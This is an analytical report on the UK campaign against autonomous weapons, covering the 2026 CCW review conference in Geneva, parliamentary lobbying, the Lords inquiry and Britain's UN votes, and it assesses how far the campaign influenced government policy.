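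At a review conference that began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the CCW's members had to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked them to approve negotiations on a new protocol, a binding addition to the convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed this in October. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) explained that their plan allowed 25 days of talks in 2027 and required a draft by the end of that year's work. The Peruvian diplomat who chaired the relevant committee proposed a slower timetable with a draft by 2028.

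Most states wanted binding rules, though the totals vary by source and forum. The global campaign, Stop Killer Robots, put worldwide support at 130 countries. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The lower figure presumably leaves out countries that don't belong to the CCW or had not spoken up in Geneva.

According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, Russia's delegate argued at a preparatory meeting in September that existing law was enough, that autonomous weapons had humanitarian advantages and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. At the conference, Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports that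 the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but gives the successive wordings in detail. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The "protocol" later became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both, and they had been removed by half past three.

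The states finally agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not commit to making it binding. The expert group is to report back in 2028. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded it was "glass half full or half empty". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The mandate leaves room for a treaty, but any one country can still block it because the decision requires consensus.

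Britain's part in this is less well documented. At the September meeting, its delegate welcomed the experts' report and looked forward to a new mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, but did not ask for negotiations or binding rules. Austria warned at the same meeting that another mandate merely to talk would solve nothing. The evidence of Britain's position at the conference itself is second-hand. Stanciuc cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, resisted binding rules.

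The account given by anonymous diplomats from other delegations fits what the government told peers in 2022 and its absence from the joint statements of 2025, though they may have simplified the British position, which sounded more open in September. Their account is also compatible with the September speech, since a government can want a broadly acceptable mandate precisely because it would not be binding. The speech committed Britain to no more than continued work in Geneva, which the outcome provides for until 2028.

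## What the campaign has done and what came of it

The UK campaign has lobbied Parliament, universities, technology workers, ministers and the public. It has been most visible in Parliament, where a few allies have repeatedly raised autonomous weapons. Its influence on government policy is much harder to show, because ministers rarely explain why they changed their wording or voted as they did, and other states and the ICRC were pressing them at the same time.

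### The parliamentary group and its allies

In summer 2021 the campaign set up an informal cross-party group for parliamentarians and their staff. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names ten members. The MPs were Alyn Smith, Kenny MacAskill, Kirsten Oswald, Darren Jones and Mick Whitley. The Lords members were the Bishop of Oxford, Lord Desai, the Conservative Baroness Hodgson, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary.

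Members receive briefings and invitations to events, and don't have to support any particular policy. This made the group easy to join, but it also makes membership weak evidence of support for a treaty. Hodgson was the only Conservative on the list, even though the Conservatives were in government at the time.

On 1 November 2021 Clement-Jones put an oral question to the government in the Lords and called for a legally binding treaty, as Smith had done in the Commons in December 2020. Lord Coaker, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked for an unequivocal commitment that there would "always be human oversight". On 23 November Browne proposed an amendment to the Armed Forces Bill that would have required the government to review what AI in weapons meant for British forces and what Britain was doing to help regulate autonomous weapons internationally. Peers used the campaign's analysis to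 criticise the government's new promise of "context-appropriate human involvement".

Browne withdrew the amendment, so it changed no law, but the minister promised to engage with parliamentarians and civil society. Some members of the group later met the minister and defence officials, and peers then tabled the nine written questions of August and September 2022. The campaign's allies had used the arguments it supplied, and ministers had to explain their position in more detail, but they refused to support a treaty.

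In late 2022 UNA-UK published the campaign's own count of parliamentary activity, which came to more than 20 questions, 10 oral interventions and three events. The campaign called this a "huge increase" over two years but gave no earlier figure for comparison. Much of the activity came from a few people. Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Oxford tabled at least eight of the nine written questions.

Clement-Jones might have asked these questions without the campaign. He had chaired the Lords committee on AI, which identified autonomous weapons as a concern in 2018, three years before the group existed. Peers used the campaign's analysis in the November debate and Lord Sentamu cited its work in May 2022, which is better evidence of its contribution. The campaign also noted that in January 2022 a secretary of state had to answer an oral question on autonomous weapons in the Commons for the first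 time.

### Evidence to the all-party group on AI

On 7 September 2022 the all-party parliamentary group on AI, which Clement-Jones co-chaired, heard six speakers on autonomous weapons. They included Verity Coyle of Amnesty International, Taniel Yusef of the UK campaign and the Bishop of Oxford.

Big Innovation Centre, the group's secretariat, included some of the campaigners' points in the recommendations it published. Yusef had warned that AI weapons could be uncontrollable, unpredictable and impossible to explain, and the recommendations mention two of these problems. Coyle had argued that machines would never reproduce the full range of human characteristics needed to comply with human rights law, and the recommendations contain a similar sentence.

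The recommendations call for an agreed definition of autonomous weapons and for international norms and standards, but not for a new treaty, which was Coyle's main request. They also suggest that responsibly developed weapons could give Britain a "competitive advantage", much as a speaker from the defence company Rebellion Defence had argued. The campaigners influenced the text, but so did people who wanted to build the technology, and the government had no duty to act on any of it.

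The group had surveyed its wider community before the meeting. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether British forces should make full use of autonomous weapons. They considered ethical concerns the least important of four possible drawbacks and were most worried that poor programming would kill unarmed civilians. The published percentages fit a sample of about 26 people, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in Parliament.

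### The House of Lords inquiry

At the end of 2022 the campaign hoped that the Lords would accept a proposal for a special one-year inquiry into autonomous weapons. It credited parliamentarians with the initiative. The Lords did set up a committee on AI in weapons systems, and Browne, Clement-Jones and Hodgson sat on it. The parliamentary group therefore probably helped bring about the inquiry, but it is unclear how much the campaign itself contributed.

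The UK campaign, Article 36 and Drone Wars UK all submitted written evidence. The campaign recommended that the government take part in "any and all" international processes to regulate autonomous weapons. On 8 June 2023 the committee questioned Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, who was then also coordinating the global campaign. Noel Sharkey and Paddy Walker appeared with him. Walker, a former cavalry officer, had co-chaired Human Rights Watch's London committee until a few weeks earlier. All three had links to the campaign's member organisations, so the committee heard the campaign's views at length.

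According to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lord Grocott asked the witnesses to name an existing weapon they would want to ban. Moyes was not sure that any current system was clearly impossible to control. He mentioned sentry guns on the Korean border that could target people autonomously, but said nobody was using them that way. He considered missile defences acceptable and the HAROP, a munition that can circle over an area looking for targets, borderline.

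Lord Hamilton asked whether Moyes would still ban the sentry guns if North Korea developed an identical system. Moyes thought he would, because it was easier to limit such weapons before armies adopted them than to make armies give them up. Sharkey offered more current examples, including Turkey's Kargu-2 drone, but admitted that campaigners had "no real evidence" for reports that it had been tested. Ten years after the London launch, campaigners still struggled to name a weapon in use that their treaty would clearly prohibit.

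Moyes's one recommendation was that the government join a resolution on autonomous weapons that states were preparing for the UN General Assembly. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems* urged the committee to press the defence procurement minister on the same point at its September session, the only one with a member of the government. The UK campaign later complained that the government had avoided mentioning the General Assembly in its evidence.

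The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life and lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. It also called for faster progress towards an effective international instrument, but did not choose between a treaty and non-binding measures. The government declined to adopt a definition in its reply of February 2024.

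The committee agreed with campaigners on the need for human control and international action. However, it had also heard from many other witnesses, and some of its members had wanted a definition from early in the inquiry. The committee stayed neutral on the treaty, which was the campaign's central demand.

### Parliament after the 2024 election

After Labour's victory, Coaker, who had pressed the Conservative government on human oversight in 2021, became a defence minister. Parallel Parliament records that he gave the government's October 2024 answer on a treaty, which pointed to the Geneva talks. He had not asked for a treaty in 2021, so he had not broken a promise, but having a sympathetic minister did not lead the government to commit to a treaty.

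The campaign looked for new allies. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, chaired its roundtable on 4 February 2025, where Alexander Kmentt, Alexi Drew and Elizabeth Minor spoke. Afterwards the campaign described the government's position as very close to the ICRC's. This was too optimistic, since ministers still would not endorse a treaty that November.

Markus Campbell-Savours chaired the July roundtable, which followed the government's defence review. He had questioned the armed forces minister in the Commons on 30 June, before the roundtable. Earlier contact with campaigners may have prompted his question, but the roundtable did not. He told participants that an original email or handwritten letter from a constituent was still one of the best ways to reach an MP.

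Peers have continued to raise the subject, sometimes without visible help from the campaign. *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment, peer warns*, from the UK Defence Journal, reported a Lords debate on AI and society on 5 June 2026, which the Archbishop of Canterbury had secured. Baroness Helic, a Conservative who is not on the published list of the campaign's group, compared autonomous weapons to the arrival of nuclear arms and asked what the government was doing to build international controls.

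### Universities and technology workers

Amnesty International UK (2020) wanted universities to promise publicly not to contribute to autonomous weapons, to make sure that researchers knew how others might use their work, and to sign the Future of Life Institute's pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

In 2021 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots advertised for Junior Fellows to take this campaign onto campuses. It wanted students or recent graduates from 13 universities, including Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College, Edinburgh and Cranfield. The fellows would work 90 hours between July and October for a stipend of £980, just under £11 an hour.

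Each fellow had to investigate relevant research at two universities and write about five pages on each. They also had to write a short article, organise an event and send a letter to their university or its departments setting out their findings. This was a lot to do in 90 hours, especially as much military research is hard for an outsider to identify.

The following year the campaign published its report on links between autonomous weapons and university research. The report's subject and timing suggest that it drew on the fellows' investigations. It is unclear how many fellows the campaign appointed, how much of their work it published separately, or whether any university changed its policy. Even a later policy change would not prove the fellowship's influence, because Amnesty's student groups were making similar demands. The campaign had the report updated in 2025.

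The UK campaign's work with technology workers followed the global campaign's "tech won't build it" programme, which encourages engineers to refuse to work on autonomous weapons. The UK campaign also planned research with people in technology and finance on how flaws in machine-learning weapons reproduce themselves and can lead to breaches of international law. The 2021 papers on the life cycle of an autonomous weapon are part of this effort.

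A life-cycle approach matters because a person watching a weapon at the moment of attack may be unable to correct a fault introduced much earlier, for example through its training data. By 2022 the government was also promising that acceptable weapons would have human involvement "throughout their lifecycle". It may have taken the idea from the campaign, but engineers and defence officials commonly think about equipment this way, so the idea could also have come from them. Yusef's evidence to the all-party group is a clearer example of the campaign's technical arguments reaching Parliament.

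### The government's votes at the United Nations

On paper, the campaign's clearest successes came at the UN General Assembly, when the government did what the campaign had asked. On 21 October 2022, Britain joined 69 other states in a statement on autonomous weapons that Austria had coordinated. UNA-UK and the campaign had urged the government to sign. In *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action*, UNA-UK welcomed the decision and described the statement as the largest of its kind to date.

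The states that signed the statement recognised growing agreement that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited and others regulated. Weeks earlier, the UK government had told peers that it opposed a legal instrument that would do this. The government could still sign because the statement did not commit it to negotiate one. The campaign may have helped to persuade ministers, but Austria was also recruiting supporters, and Britain gave up little by joining.

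A year later Austria and its partners proposed the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. WILPF UK wrote to the Prime Minister and a secretary of state asking for their support. In October 2023 UNA-UK and other organisations sent the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, an open letter that presented the vote as an opportunity to respond to the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026.

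The Foreign Office replied that it was "considering the resolution seriously" and had discussed the text with its sponsors. Days before the vote, the campaign called the government's failure to declare its position "incredible and grossly inadequate". Britain then voted in favour. WILPF UK's *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed* reported a vote of 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and called it a "huge win" after a lot of work by the campaign.

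Campaigners got the vote they wanted, but Britain might well have voted that way anyway. UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks* lists 25 co-sponsors besides Austria, ten of them NATO members. Opposing the resolution would have separated Britain from many of its allies. Supporting it committed Britain to little, because the resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others on what to do next. The letter may have made an abstention more embarrassing, but nothing in the published part of the Foreign Office's reply suggests it changed anyone's mind.

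Britain almost certainly voted for the next resolution too. The General Assembly adopted it on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Britain was not among the three opponents named by the United Nations (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) or the 15 abstaining states named by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

In 2025 the assembly went further and called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The final vote on 1 December was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Britain was probably in the majority again, but the totals don't show how each state voted.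 Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to the committee's 2026 resolution. It is unclear whether Britain was among the 163.

These votes are an unreliable measure of the campaign's progress towards a treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind governments to negotiate, and in 2025 Britain took no part in the joint statements by states that were ready to negotiate.

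### Pledges, letters and a petition

The global campaign, Stop Killer Robots, also asks parliamentarians to sign its *parliamentary pledge*, in which they promise to support their governments in negotiating a new law that "rejects the automation of killing" and ensures meaningful human control. The number of British signatories would therefore be better evidence of support for a treaty than the membership of the UK group, but no British total is available.

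Drone Wars UK's *Urge your MP to oppose Killer Robots* gives constituents a letter to copy that asks their MP to join the cross-party group. It suggests that a handwritten letter will have more impact than an email and asks people to share any replies. It gives no figures for letters sent or MPs recruited, so there is no way to judge whether the appeal worked.

The petition *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, on Parliament's website, asked the government to support a treaty and meaningful human control over every use of force. It opened on 16 October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference. Its creator, Andy Bailey, has the same name as the campaign's coordinator, but they may be different people, since the name is common and the petition does not mention the campaign.

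By 4 November, 212 people had signed the petition. Petitions need 10,000 signatures for a government response and 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. At its early pace of about 11 signatures a day, the petition would have roughly 2,000 when it closes on 16 April 2027.
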